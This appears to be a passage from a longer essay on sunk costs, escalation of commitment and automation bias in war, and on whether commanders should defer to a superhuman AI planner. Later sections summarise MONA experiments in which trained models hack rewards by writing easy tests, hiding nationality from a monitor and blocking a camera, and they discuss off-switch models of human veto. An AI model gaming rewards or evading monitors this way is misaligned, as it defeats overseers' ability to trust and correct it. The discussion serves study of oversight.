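A year later, Johnston was defending Atlanta against Sherman, whose army was much larger. From early May 1864 he fell back from one strong position to the next as Sherman kept outflanking him. He repelled a direct assault at Kennesaw Mountain in June, but by 10 July he had retreated across the Chattahoochee, the last big river before the city.

On 16 July the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, asked Johnston for his plans. Johnston replied that they depended on what the enemy did, and that he was watching for a chance to fight on good terms. He was also preparing Atlanta so that militia could hold it for a day or two and free his army to manoeuvre.

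Davis removed him the next day and appointed John Bell Hood, who was known for attacking. Hood attacked Sherman on 20, 22 and 28 July and lost thousands of men he couldn't replace. Atlanta fell on 2 September.

Davis's decision fits both reactions to a loss. He aborted a plan that meant steadily giving up ground, and he chose a commander likely to gamble on winning it back. But he also had a reasonable complaint, because Johnston had given him no date, place or result by which to judge the retreat.

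Historians still dispute whether Johnston's strategy was working. His defenders say he was saving his army and wearing down Northern patience before the presidential election in November, which Lincoln might have lost if Atlanta had held out. Grant wrote in his memoirs that Johnston's tactics were right because a longer war might have exhausted the North. Johnston's critics think he would have given up Atlanta too, perhaps sooner than Hood did, and point out that he had already failed to relieve Vicksburg. Some also defend Hood, arguing that his attacks were well conceived but badly carried out, and that Davis had appointed him to fight.

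## Sunk costs and the pull to persist

A commander who resists the urge to abort a good plan can still stay too long with a bad one. Fear of further losses can make people stop, but losses they have already suffered often keep them going, because stopping seems to make those losses pointless.

A *sunk cost* is something already spent that cannot be recovered. The *sunk-cost error* is to treat it as a reason in itself to continue or stop. A commander should still use past losses as possible evidence about whether the plan is working.

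### One casualty figure, three arguments

Suppose an army is attacking a port that its commander thinks is worth up to 3,000 casualties. The planner forecast 1,000 casualties by now, but there have been 2,000, and it expects 1,000 more before the port falls. If p is the chance of success from here, continuing is worth p × 3,000 − 1,000 and stopping is worth 0, so the attack is worth continuing if p is above one third. The first 2,000 casualties don't affect the choice because the army has suffered them either way.

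Three officers argue about what to do:

- The first says that 2,000 people will have suffered for nothing if the army stops. This is the sunk-cost error in its usual form.
- The second adds up the whole bill, gets 3,000 casualties for a port worth 3,000, and wants to stop because success isn't even certain. This is the same error in reverse.
- The third points out that losses are twice the forecast, so the planner has probably underestimated the garrison. She cuts the chance of success from 70% to 45% and raises the expected further casualties to 1,500. Going on is now worth 0.45 × 3,000 − 1,500 = −150, so she would stop.

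Only the third officer uses the losses properly. If she had lowered her estimate of the chance of success no further than 60%, going on would have been worth +300, and by the same reasoning she would have continued.

The first and third arguments are easy to confuse because both start from the size of the losses. Unexpectedly heavy losses are good evidence that a plan is in trouble, but they also make stopping feel more wasteful, so the sunk-cost error becomes more tempting as the evidence against the plan grows.

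Stopping may also do future harm, such as damaging morale or causing an ally to lose confidence. The staff should include these harms in the calculation but estimate them separately, since people can easily disguise "we can't let these losses be for nothing" as a point about morale.

### The half-finished sacrifice

A commander halfway through a sacrifice has already taken the losses, but the gains are still to come. Continuing can therefore be right even when the plan no longer looks good enough to start.

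Suppose the army can take the same port by first losing 1,000 soldiers in a diversion and then 200 in the main attack. At the start, the plan needs a chance of success above 1,200/3,000, or 40%. After the diversion, it needs only 200/3,000, or about 7%. If the chance has dropped to 20% by then, the commander should still finish the plan because only 200 more soldiers would be lost, even though it would not have been worth starting at 20%. An observer might mistake this for the sunk-cost error.

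The same reasoning can be dangerous, because the losses from one last push nearly always look small. Suppose each push on the port causes 200 casualties. The staff are 80% sure that each push has a 10% chance of working, and they think there is a 20% chance that the port can't fall. The first push then has an 8% chance of working and is worth 0.08 × 3,000 − 200 = +40. Each failure makes it more likely that the port can't fall, so the staff should recalculate before every push. If they kept using the first result, they would never stop. After six failures another push is still worth about +4, but after seven it is worth −3 and the army should stop.

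*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) discusses a similar case, in which someone who has waited a long time for a bus considers taking a taxi. Waiting longer can be rational, since the bus may be closer than ever, but a long wait is also some evidence that the bus isn't coming.

### Do people really throw good money after bad?

Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had invested $10 million in a plane that radar couldn't detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and far more economical one. Of these students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the budget anyway. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing on the plane and that an employee wanted to use its last $1 million of research money to develop one. Only 10 agreed.

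Past spending also made students more optimistic. In another version, those who had already invested gave the finished plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% for those who hadn't. If losses in war have a similar effect, they will inflate the commander's estimate of the plan's chance of success, which is one of the few checks on the planner's estimate.

The airline story may only show that people like finishing things. Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment avoids this problem. They randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets each and the other two groups about 3.3. The difference had faded by the second half of the season, and the sample was only 54 people, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

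*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) tests the effect more cleanly. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a strictly better one. Their past work gave them no good reason to keep the worse ticket, but 23% kept it. Only about a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results. For decisions about continuing a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone who has already invested will be keener to continue than someone who hasn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Results varied widely between studies, and training in economics made no clear difference.

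Roth and colleagues also found that the sunk-cost effect was stronger in project decisions when a long time had passed since the first investment. Long campaigns may therefore be more prone to it, but the finding comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways too.

### Does it matter who made the first decision?

The problem's other name, *escalation of commitment*, comes from Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. It means putting more into a failing course of action. Staw had 240 business students act as a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the divisions.

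Students who had chosen a division themselves and then seen it fail gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people who feel responsible for a failure invest more to justify themselves.

This finding has not held up well. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people and got these averages:

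| Money given to the division chosen first | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| After good results | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| After bad results | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves, but they gave less after bad results than after good ones. The extra money for their own choice was also larger after success ($2.5 million) than after failure ($1.4 million). If people were mainly trying to justify a failure, the extra should have been larger after failure.

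A replication with 365 Polish speakers, published in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility. The researchers did not ask participants to justify their first choice in writing, as Staw's students had, and this may have made them feel less responsible. Real losses might matter too. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) reports that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment.

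In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey offer a simpler explanation for the effect of responsibility. People who choose an option usually prefer it, while people who are given someone else's choice include some who don't. The choosers will therefore stick with the option more often, even if they aren't defending their pride. This fits Dhanda and colleagues' averages better than Staw's explanation does.

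There is fairly good evidence that past spending makes people persist, but weak evidence that they do so out of guilt about their own decision.

### Soldiers who died in vain

Arkes and Blumer mention that during the Vietnam War some people opposed ending the fighting before total victory because that would waste the lives already lost. Most of the public doesn't seem to think that way, since support for a war usually falls as casualties rise. John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold.

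William Boettcher and Michael Cobb tested the sunk-cost argument during the Iraq War in *"Don't Let Them Die in Vain"* (2009), a survey experiment that presented casualties as an investment that withdrawal would waste. This framing raised support for continuing among people who thought the invasion had been right, but backfired among those who thought the invasion had been wrong. A headquarters that already believes in its planner may resemble the first group.

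Other research suggests that the public treats casualties partly as evidence. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Success Matters* (2005) that Americans' willingness to accept casualties in Iraq depended heavily on whether they expected the war to succeed. This reasoning is closer to the third officer's than to the first's.

Leaders may nonetheless gain from honouring sunk costs. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they persisted after a prior investment. Without a prior investment, the pattern reversed. A commander who wants to look competent may therefore have a selfish reason to continue, even without misjudging the plan.

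### Gambling for resurrection

George Downs and David Rocke described a stronger selfish reason in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Citizens often can't tell whether a war is going badly because of bad luck or bad leadership, so they remove leaders who lose. The threat of removal discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but once a war is going badly, it encourages them to continue, because only an unlikely victory can keep them in office.

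Suppose a government can accept a moderate defeat now, with a value of −30 to the country. If it fights on, it has a 10% chance of a victory with a value of 50 and a 90% chance of a disaster with a value of −80. The expected value of fighting on is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 80 = −67, which is much worse for the country than −30. But if the leader will lose office after any defeat, fighting on raises the leader's chance of staying in power from 0% to 10%.

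The leader is looking only at future consequences and would gamble in the same way if the war had caused no losses so far, so this isn't the sunk-cost error. Teaching leaders to ignore past losses therefore wouldn't help. Making a moderate defeat survivable for them, or a disastrous one worse for them, might help. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that Germany's rulers in the First World War expected severe punishment even for a moderate defeat, and so had little reason to settle for one.

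Lower-ranking officers can face a similar choice. The battalion commanders who refused to press the attack at Tilly-la-Campagne lost their commands, so others had reason to keep attacking as long as success was even slightly possible.

An AI planner has no office to lose, but it could make the same gamble if it is instructed to maximise the chance of victory. It would then score a negotiated settlement the same as the destruction of the army, because neither is a victory. In the example, it would recommend fighting on, because a 10% chance of victory is better than none. AlphaGo, which ignored the margin, played moves that lost points once it was behind. The risk follows from the scoring, so no experiment on military planners is needed to see it. The commander has to tell the planner how much worse a disaster is than a settlement.

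### Failures later described as intended

A commander who has persisted too long can also claim that the losses were planned. The Canadian attack on Verrières Ridge is one disputed case, and three larger battles show what kind of evidence can test such a claim.

Germany attacked the French fortress city of Verdun on 21 February 1916. By the end of the year each side had suffered more than 300,000 casualties, and the French had retaken much of the lost ground. Erich von Falkenhayn, who had directed the German army, wrote after the war that he had not needed to take the city. His memoirs include a memorandum he said he gave the Kaiser around Christmas 1915. It proposed attacking a place that France would defend with every man it had, so that the French army would bleed to death.

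Nobody has found a copy of the memorandum from 1915. The Fifth Army, which carried out the attack, had orders to capture the fortress, and its commanders later denied knowing of any plan to wear the French down. The historian Gerd Krumeich has argued that Falkenhayn invented the memorandum to excuse his failure.

On the other hand, Falkenhayn had doubted since late 1914 that Germany could win outright. Before the attack he kept the reserves under his own control and refused to let the Fifth Army advance on both banks of the Meuse at once. Both choices would be strange if he meant to capture the fortress. Robert Foley's *German Strategy and the Path to Verdun* (2005) argues that he did intend a battle of attrition. Historians still disagree. But even if Foley is right, the plan failed, because it needed France to lose far more men than Germany and the losses were nearly equal.

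Operation Mars began on 25 November 1942, six days into the Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad. Soviet armies under Georgy Zhukov attacked the Rzhev salient, a German-held bulge west of Moscow, and failed within about a month. Official Russian figures put Soviet losses at roughly 70,000 dead or missing and 145,000 wounded or sick. In his memoirs, Zhukov presents the attack as a way of keeping German troops away from Stalingrad.

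David Glantz rejected the claim that the Rzhev attack was a diversion in *Zhukov's Greatest Defeat* (1999). By his count, the Soviet forces in the Moscow sector had about 1.9 million men, against 1.1 million around Stalingrad, and their objectives were far too ambitious for a diversion. Many of those men were defending Moscow, however, which weakens the size comparison. Antony Beevor, in *The Second World War* (2012), replied that the guns at Stalingrad received several times as much ammunition. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence chief, also claimed in his memoirs that Moscow had deliberately leaked the Rzhev attack to the Germans.

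Many historians accept Glantz's view that Mars was a serious attempt to win. The leak and the ammunition suggest that Moscow may at least have given it a lower priority than Stalingrad. The ammunition is perhaps the most useful evidence, because a staff has to allocate shells before it knows the result and would not send most of them to the less important battle just to have an excuse later.

Russia's advance on Kyiv is the most recent and least evenly balanced case. On 25 March 2022, a month into the invasion, Colonel General Sergei Rudskoi said that Russian forces had surrounded Kyiv and other cities to tie down Ukrainian troops and keep them out of the Donbas region in the east. Four days later, a deputy defence minister said that Russia would sharply reduce operations near Kyiv, this time to build trust for peace talks.

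The earlier evidence points strongly to an attempt to take Kyiv. On the first day, Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside the city, which made sense mainly as a way to bring in more troops quickly. On 26 February the state news agency RIA Novosti published, then removed, an article celebrating a victory that hadn't happened. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Russia planned to invade over ten days and annex the country by August. One of its authors was a Ukrainian general, but the independent evidence is consistent with its account.

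Few analysts outside Russia accept that the advance was a feint. It did tie down Ukrainian troops, but almost any attack on a capital would do that, including one that was meant to succeed and failed.

Falkenhayn, Zhukov and Rudskoi all gave their explanations after things had gone wrong. With a planner that everyone believes to be superior, the explanation is available from the first day. An officer who sees an unexpected loss can say, without any prompting from the planner, that the planner must have intended it, and the planner's past successes make this sound reasonable. If the officer says the same about every loss, no bad news can count against the plan. The obvious protection is a record of what the planner forecast beforehand.

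### When the commander didn't write the plan

A commander might find it easier to stop a plan that an AI wrote, because the commander wouldn't be defending their own idea. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee, Keil and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment. Students circled as many letter a's in a text as they could in one minute. Some set their own target, some received a target that another student had set, and some took over a target that a predecessor had already missed. After a failure, each student divided two more minutes between the old target and a new task.

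Students who had set the target gave it 71% of their time, those who had received it gave it 60%, and those who had inherited the failure gave it 51%. Only the gap between the first and last groups was statistically clear. A commander who carries out a planner's campaign from the start is most like the middle group, so the experiment offers limited reassurance. A replacement who arrives halfway through is more like the last group. Even for that group, 51% may just mean that students with no strong opinion split their time evenly.

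People with less to justify can still escalate their commitment. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both increased escalation, but neither was necessary for it.

Some commanders will also have more to justify than if they had written the plan themselves. For a general who adopted the planner's course of action over the whole staff's objections, stopping would mean admitting that the staff were right, and perhaps that the general had trusted a machine over experienced officers. If Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right about preferences, the general would persist even without this embarrassment, because only someone who strongly believed in the plan would have overruled everyone. A general who adopted the plan reluctantly, on orders from above, should find it much easier to stop.

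The army may also have a sunk cost in the planner itself. After years of buying the system, training with it and defending it to politicians, people could see abandoning one campaign as admitting that the whole programme was a mistake. All of this is inferred from experiments on students and companies, none of which tested commanders with an AI-written plan.

The evidence is shaky for remedies such as replacing the commander or making people account for their decisions. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed 2021 attempt to reproduce a 1992 study of techniques for reducing escalation. Another FORRT entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a 2022 study that found mixed results on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

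### Accepting "continue" every morning

A commander who doesn't care about past losses can still persist with a failing plan by accepting the planner's advice each day. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it enough, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simulated flight task, when a mostly reliable aid failed to flag an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people with no aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions when their instruments correctly showed otherwise.

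The effect also appears in medicine, where a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, *Automation bias*, found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The West Point cadets' results suggest that training may help, but the cadets could form their own opinion of each picture. Officers who can't follow a superhuman plan have much less to check it against.

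Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same campaign, even though they seem contradictory. Staff might too readily accept the planner's advice to continue while its record is clean, then lose all confidence in it after one visible mistake. If the apparent mistake was a deliberate sacrifice, they will have failed to check the planner early on and later abandoned a plan they should have continued.

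The planner could also escalate its commitment to a failing plan. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), Emilio Barkett, Olivia Long and Paul Kröger gave language models a version of Staw's investment task. In the 4,000 trials where a model acted alone, as investor or adviser, it showed very little escalation and mostly moved money away from the failing division.

The results changed when models discussed the decision with each other. Groups of equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, and groups with a hierarchy in 46.2%. In another experiment, the researchers told a model that it was under heavy organisational and personal pressure, and it gave the failing division an average of 69% of the money.

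The pressured model may partly have been playing the role it was given, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. A business exercise is also very different from a military campaign. But if the result for groups carries over, a headquarters that wants a second opinion on a failing operation should question its planners separately and not tell them how much the operation has cost so far, unless they need that figure to judge whether it is working.

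## Should a commander follow a plan that seems to be failing?

A commander deciding whether to go on should count only the gains and losses still to come. Suppose that, measured from today, a sound plan is worth 100 on average, a faulty plan carried through to the end costs 200, and stopping now costs 40. If p is the chance that the plan is faulty, continuing is worth:

100 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 100 − 300p

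In the earlier example, stopping is worth −40. A setback raises the chance of a fault to 25%, which makes continuing worth 25, so the commander should continue. If the setback also doesn't match the planner's forecast, the chance is 57% and continuing is worth about −71, so the commander should stop. The two choices have equal value when the chance of a fault is about 47%.

Continuing can be right even when its expected value is negative, because stopping can be worse. At a 40% chance of a fault, continuing is worth −20 and stopping is worth −40. A commander who stopped as soon as the value of continuing fell below zero would stop at a 33% chance of a fault, which is too early.

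### Stopping halfway, holding back and waiting

The loss from stopping changes during an operation. If half the army has crossed a river, stopping might mean a loss of 150, and the commander should go on unless the chance of a fault is above 83%. If stopping would mean a loss of 250, more than the loss from carrying out the faulty plan, the army should finish crossing even if everyone is sure the plan is faulty. The loss from stopping may be small again a day later, when the whole force is across and can defend itself.

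The commander may also be able to continue the plan with part of the army. Suppose holding back a third of the army reduces the value of a sound plan from 100 to 70 and the loss caused by a faulty one from 200 to 90.

| Chance of a fault | Continue with everything | Continue but hold part back | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 54 | −40 |
| 25% | 25 | 30 | −40 |
| 57% | −71 | −21 | −40 |
| 75% | −125 | −50 | −40 |

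With these numbers, holding back is the best choice when the chance of a fault is between about 21% and 69%. But some sacrifices work only if the whole force follows them up. If holding back reduces the value of a sound plan to 10, then holding back is worth −15 at a 25% chance of a fault, which is worse than continuing with the whole force, and −47 at a 57% chance, which is worse than stopping.

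Waiting for more evidence can also be worthwhile. Suppose the chance of a fault is 57%, and the commander can check one more forecast, as informative as the last, before deciding. If the forecast proves right, the chance of a fault falls back to 25% and the commander continues; otherwise it rises to 84% and the commander stops. Waiting is worth about −10 on average, so it is better than stopping at once unless the delay itself reduces that value by more than 30.

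All of this depends on p, the probability of a fault, which the commander and the planner may estimate differently. If the staff put it at 57% and the planner still puts it at 5%, the commander has to decide whose estimate to use.

### The case for deference

The argument for using the planner's figure has three premises:

1. A commander's duty is to achieve the objective while exposing soldiers and civilians to as little risk as possible.
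2. The planner does this better than the commander would, and the army knows it.
3. When the planner recommends something baffling, its general record is the best evidence the commander has about that recommendation.

If all three are true, a commander who overrules the planner is choosing a worse expected result for other people. Simpson concludes that the commander has a duty to comply. He compares the commander to a doctor whose patients do better when the doctor follows an AI system's advice. The doctor would only have to check that the system suited the case. Likewise, the commander would confirm that the planner suited the operation, and then have little to do but accept its recommendation.

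Hill and Blair add that commanders will not have time to question the planner properly, since nobody could check its explanations fast enough during the fighting. But they support deference in fewer cases than Simpson does, because they want a person to step in when independently built systems disagree.

Few people would reject the first premise. The other two are more doubtful, especially once a plan has started to go wrong.

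### Does a good record carry over to war?

Simpson himself doubts that training can settle the second premise. A planner is useful only if it predicts the enemy well, and an army can't train against its real enemy. Once the war starts, the enemy adapts, so the commander has to keep asking whether the planner's record still applies.

Simpson gives an example from simulated air combat, where an AI pilot beat a human 5–0. The AI preferred to fly straight at its opponent and shoot. Human pilots avoid this because they could easily collide, and training rules forbid it. Simpson notes that how well this would work in a real aircraft is a separate question.

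*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) makes a stronger version of the objection. AI predictions get worse where data are scarce, and the most important military decisions have the least data. A planner has no record of nuclear wars to learn from, for instance, so it would have to rely on simulated ones.

The best reply is that human experience has the same weakness. A general's wins in exercises don't prove that he can beat this enemy either. The choice between them depends on whether the planner loses more of its skill than the general does when the war starts, which nobody has measured. If the planner was far ahead in training, it could lose a lot and still be the better judge.

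The planner's overall record can also be misleading because it includes decisions the commander would have made anyway. Suppose the planner has made 1,000 recommendations. The commander would have done the same thing without it in 900 cases, and the planner was wrong in 10 of them. The commander would have rejected the other 100 recommendations, and 40 of those were wrong. The planner has been right 95% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the two disagreed.

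Deferring is still the better policy here if the commander was right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements. But 60% is a much weaker reason to risk a brigade than 95%, and accuracy in disagreements is the figure that matters when a plan looks like a failure. That figure is also very hard to measure outside exercises, because nobody sees how the rejected course of action would have turned out.

### Does the commander know anything the planner does not?

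The third premise fails if the commander has relevant information that the planner lacks. Suppose a general hears in confidence that an ally will withdraw its troops on Friday. A planner without this information could recommend a disastrous attack for Saturday, however good its judgement is.

A general who doubts a planned attack because of information the planner lacks should give the planner that information. If the planner takes it into account and still recommends the attack, the information is no longer much of a reason to overrule the planner. The general may be forbidden to share it, or the planner may not understand its importance, but these cases should be exceptions.

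Some knowledge is harder to pass on. A general who has just visited a division may feel that it is close to breaking without being able to say why. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) defends this kind of judgement. It uses *coup d'œil*, a term from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole.

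Commanders probably have this ability to some degree. But not every feeling of dread is reliable, and a general halfway through a painful sacrifice will have many. An army could test how reliable these feelings are by asking its generals to write them down as forecasts, such as a 60% chance that the division breaks within three days, and checking those forecasts as it checks the planner's.

The commander also knows more about what the campaign is for. A planner may know better than anyone how to take a port, but the government has to decide how many lives the port is worth, and it may change its mind during the attack.

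### Would a human catch the planner's mistakes?

A human check on a superhuman planner can be useful because such planners sometimes make mistakes that people can see. In the KataGo games, amateurs could see the danger to the program's stones while its estimated chance of winning was close to 100%.

People overseeing real warning systems have sometimes caught a machine's mistake and sometimes missed it. Johnson cites an example of each, though neither system was anything like a superhuman planner. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov refused to believe an automated warning of incoming missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for a missile. In 2003, a Patriot air-defence system misidentified an American F-18 as an enemy. Its human operators failed to correct it, and the pilot died.

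Someone who defends deference can accept that humans would catch some errors but argue that they would also stop good plans, as the experts watching AlphaGo would have stopped move 37. A human check is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes, which depends on how well people can tell good plans from bad ones.

### The case that command cannot be handed over

Johnson bases his main argument on the "OODA loop" of the American military theorist John Boyd, in which a commander repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. In orienting, the commander uses experience, culture and new information to interpret the observations. Johnson thinks that machines may help with observing but can't replace human orientation. Someone has to decide which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, when to show restraint, and when to ask for peace. This argument doesn't depend on whether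 people or machines make better predictions.

He adds that the boundary between predicting and deciding is hard to maintain, because a planner that chooses which facts and options to show has already shaped the decision. He also worries that if senior commanders use AI tools to manage every small action from a distance, junior officers won't get the practice they will need when an enemy cuts communications.

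Johnson's 2022 argument covers only "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks. He accepts that a more general system could in principle complete the whole loop without people. His doubts about prediction therefore apply less to the planner considered here, which by assumption plans better than its commanders. The moral and political questions remain, because planning better doesn't give it the authority to decide how much to sacrifice for a victory.

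People probably can't settle all of these questions in advance. Participants in an Army War College conference that Breaking Defense reported on imagined commanders typing in how many American soldiers' deaths they would accept to save 100 civilians, then following the plan that came out. But people often don't know what they would accept until they face the choice, and no list of exchange rates will cover everything that happens in a war. That is a reason to ask the commander again when something new comes up, but it doesn't mean the commander must make every decision.

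Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry more about how years of reliance would affect commanders. They think officers develop judgement by using it, so an army that always defers will eventually have nobody who can tell when it shouldn't. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. They also warn that designers can build political choices into a system where commanders won't see them.

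Their remedies include written accounts of how commanders reached their decisions, regular attempts to find fault with a plan, and a way to carry on without the system. These seem sensible, and commanders can adopt most of them and still follow the planner in a real operation. If overruling the planner causes deaths, officers should practise their judgement in exercises instead.

### Allowing only steps that people can approve in advance

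A more radical solution is to train the planner so that it never learns plans people can't judge. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a method for this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They were mainly worried about *reward hacking*, where a program gets a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They point out that a baffling strategy like move 37 may be a good idea that people never found, or it may score well only because the scoring is wrong in unfamiliar situations.

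This matters even for a planner that shares the commander's aim, because its simulator may contain mistakes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early loss earns credit if it leads to a later win, which is how programs discover sacrifices that no person taught them. MONA rewards each step separately:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must give it without seeing how the step turned out. A program trained this way can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer could recognise beforehand as useful.

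Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary training in three experiments:

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code scored well on them and badly on proper ones. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the proper ones.
- A model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to smuggle it through by describing the same finances more or less favourably, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
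- A simple program on a grid had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera with one block, so that it could push both in and collect the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one.

In a variation on the loan experiment, the smuggling returned when approval came from simulating the rest of the task and looking at the result. A headquarters would have the same problem if it ran each proposed step through a war game before approving it, because the approval would then let in any mistakes in the war game, which it was supposed to keep out.

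These were small tests, two of them with only two steps, and none involved an opponent. MONA doesn't stop a program from cheating within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues intended it for systems whose plans people could no longer check, and didn't recommend it for the much less capable systems of early 2025.

The MONA paper acknowledges that it would be difficult or impossible for a program trained with this method to learn a move like move 37, because the foresight behind that move surprised people. Sherman expected disaster at Vicksburg, so a planner trained with him as overseer would never have learned Grant's plan.

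Whether a commander should refuse every baffling sacrifice depends on how many are faulty. Suppose a sound one raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points and a faulty one lowers it by 40. Refusing them all is better if more than 15/55, or about 27%, are faulty. No army has the data to estimate that share for a military planner. A share above 27% seems plausible early on, when the planner has little record and its simulator is untested, but might not after years of good results.

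Overseers can also compromise by loosening the rule for approval. The strictest rule allows a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, while a looser one requires only that they see why it would help the planner. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version in which the program plans freely for a fixed number of steps and needs approval for where it ends up. An army could let the planner direct each day's fighting freely while officers judged the position predicted for that evening. That would allow what Spielmann called sham sacrifices, if they brought an advantage the same day, but not longer-term sacrifices whose purpose nobody could follow. In the camera experiment, planning further ahead generally improved the program's performance but also made cheating more common.

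### What governments have promised

Official commitments require much less than this. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

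Talks at the United Nations have concentrated on weapons that choose their own targets. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of these weapons in September. In November, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). In June, by contrast, Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

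As Bessent described it, the agreement covers launching an operation, but it doesn't clearly cover who may stop one halfway or whether the human involved has to understand the plan.

Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is involved in every shot but has no time to decide anything. A commander who approves a plan without being able to judge it may be in a similar position, even with a week to think about it.

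### When a veto helps

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of when a human veto is worth having. In the model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure how good a certain action would be. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

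"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human is rational, and so stops the action exactly when it would do harm, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be harmful, because the robot loses nothing by using the information in the human's decision.

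The commander's problem has the same form. With a 25% chance of a fault, always continuing was worth 25. The table shows how the value changes depending on who holds the veto.

| Who holds the veto | Faulty plans stopped | Sound plans stopped | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 65 |
| A fairly good judge | 80% | 20% | 36 |
| A stubborn commander who never stops | 0% | 0% | 25 |
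| A fearful commander | 80% | 60% | −6 |
| Someone who always stops | 100% | 100% | −40 |

The fearful commander catches as many faulty plans as the fairly good judge but also stops most of the sound ones, so the army would do better with no veto. In this example, a veto helps only if the commander stops faulty plans at more than about 2.6 times the rate at which they stop sound ones. With the stubborn commander, the army does as well as it would with no veto.

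The same fearful commander would be slightly useful if the chance of a fault were 57%. The sensible default would then be to stop, which is worth −40, and letting this commander choose would raise the average to about −34. Human judgement helps most when the odds are close to the break-even point, because a little extra information is most likely to improve the decision there.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also have a formula for imperfect humans. If the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of waiting for the human is:

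σ² × (how strongly the human responds to value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot)

The first term measures how quickly, on average, the human becomes more likely to allow an action as the action gets better. A fearful commander who stops nearly everything hardly responds to a plan's quality, so the first term is small. Frequent overruling also makes the second term large. For a stubborn commander who never intervenes, both terms are close to zero. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

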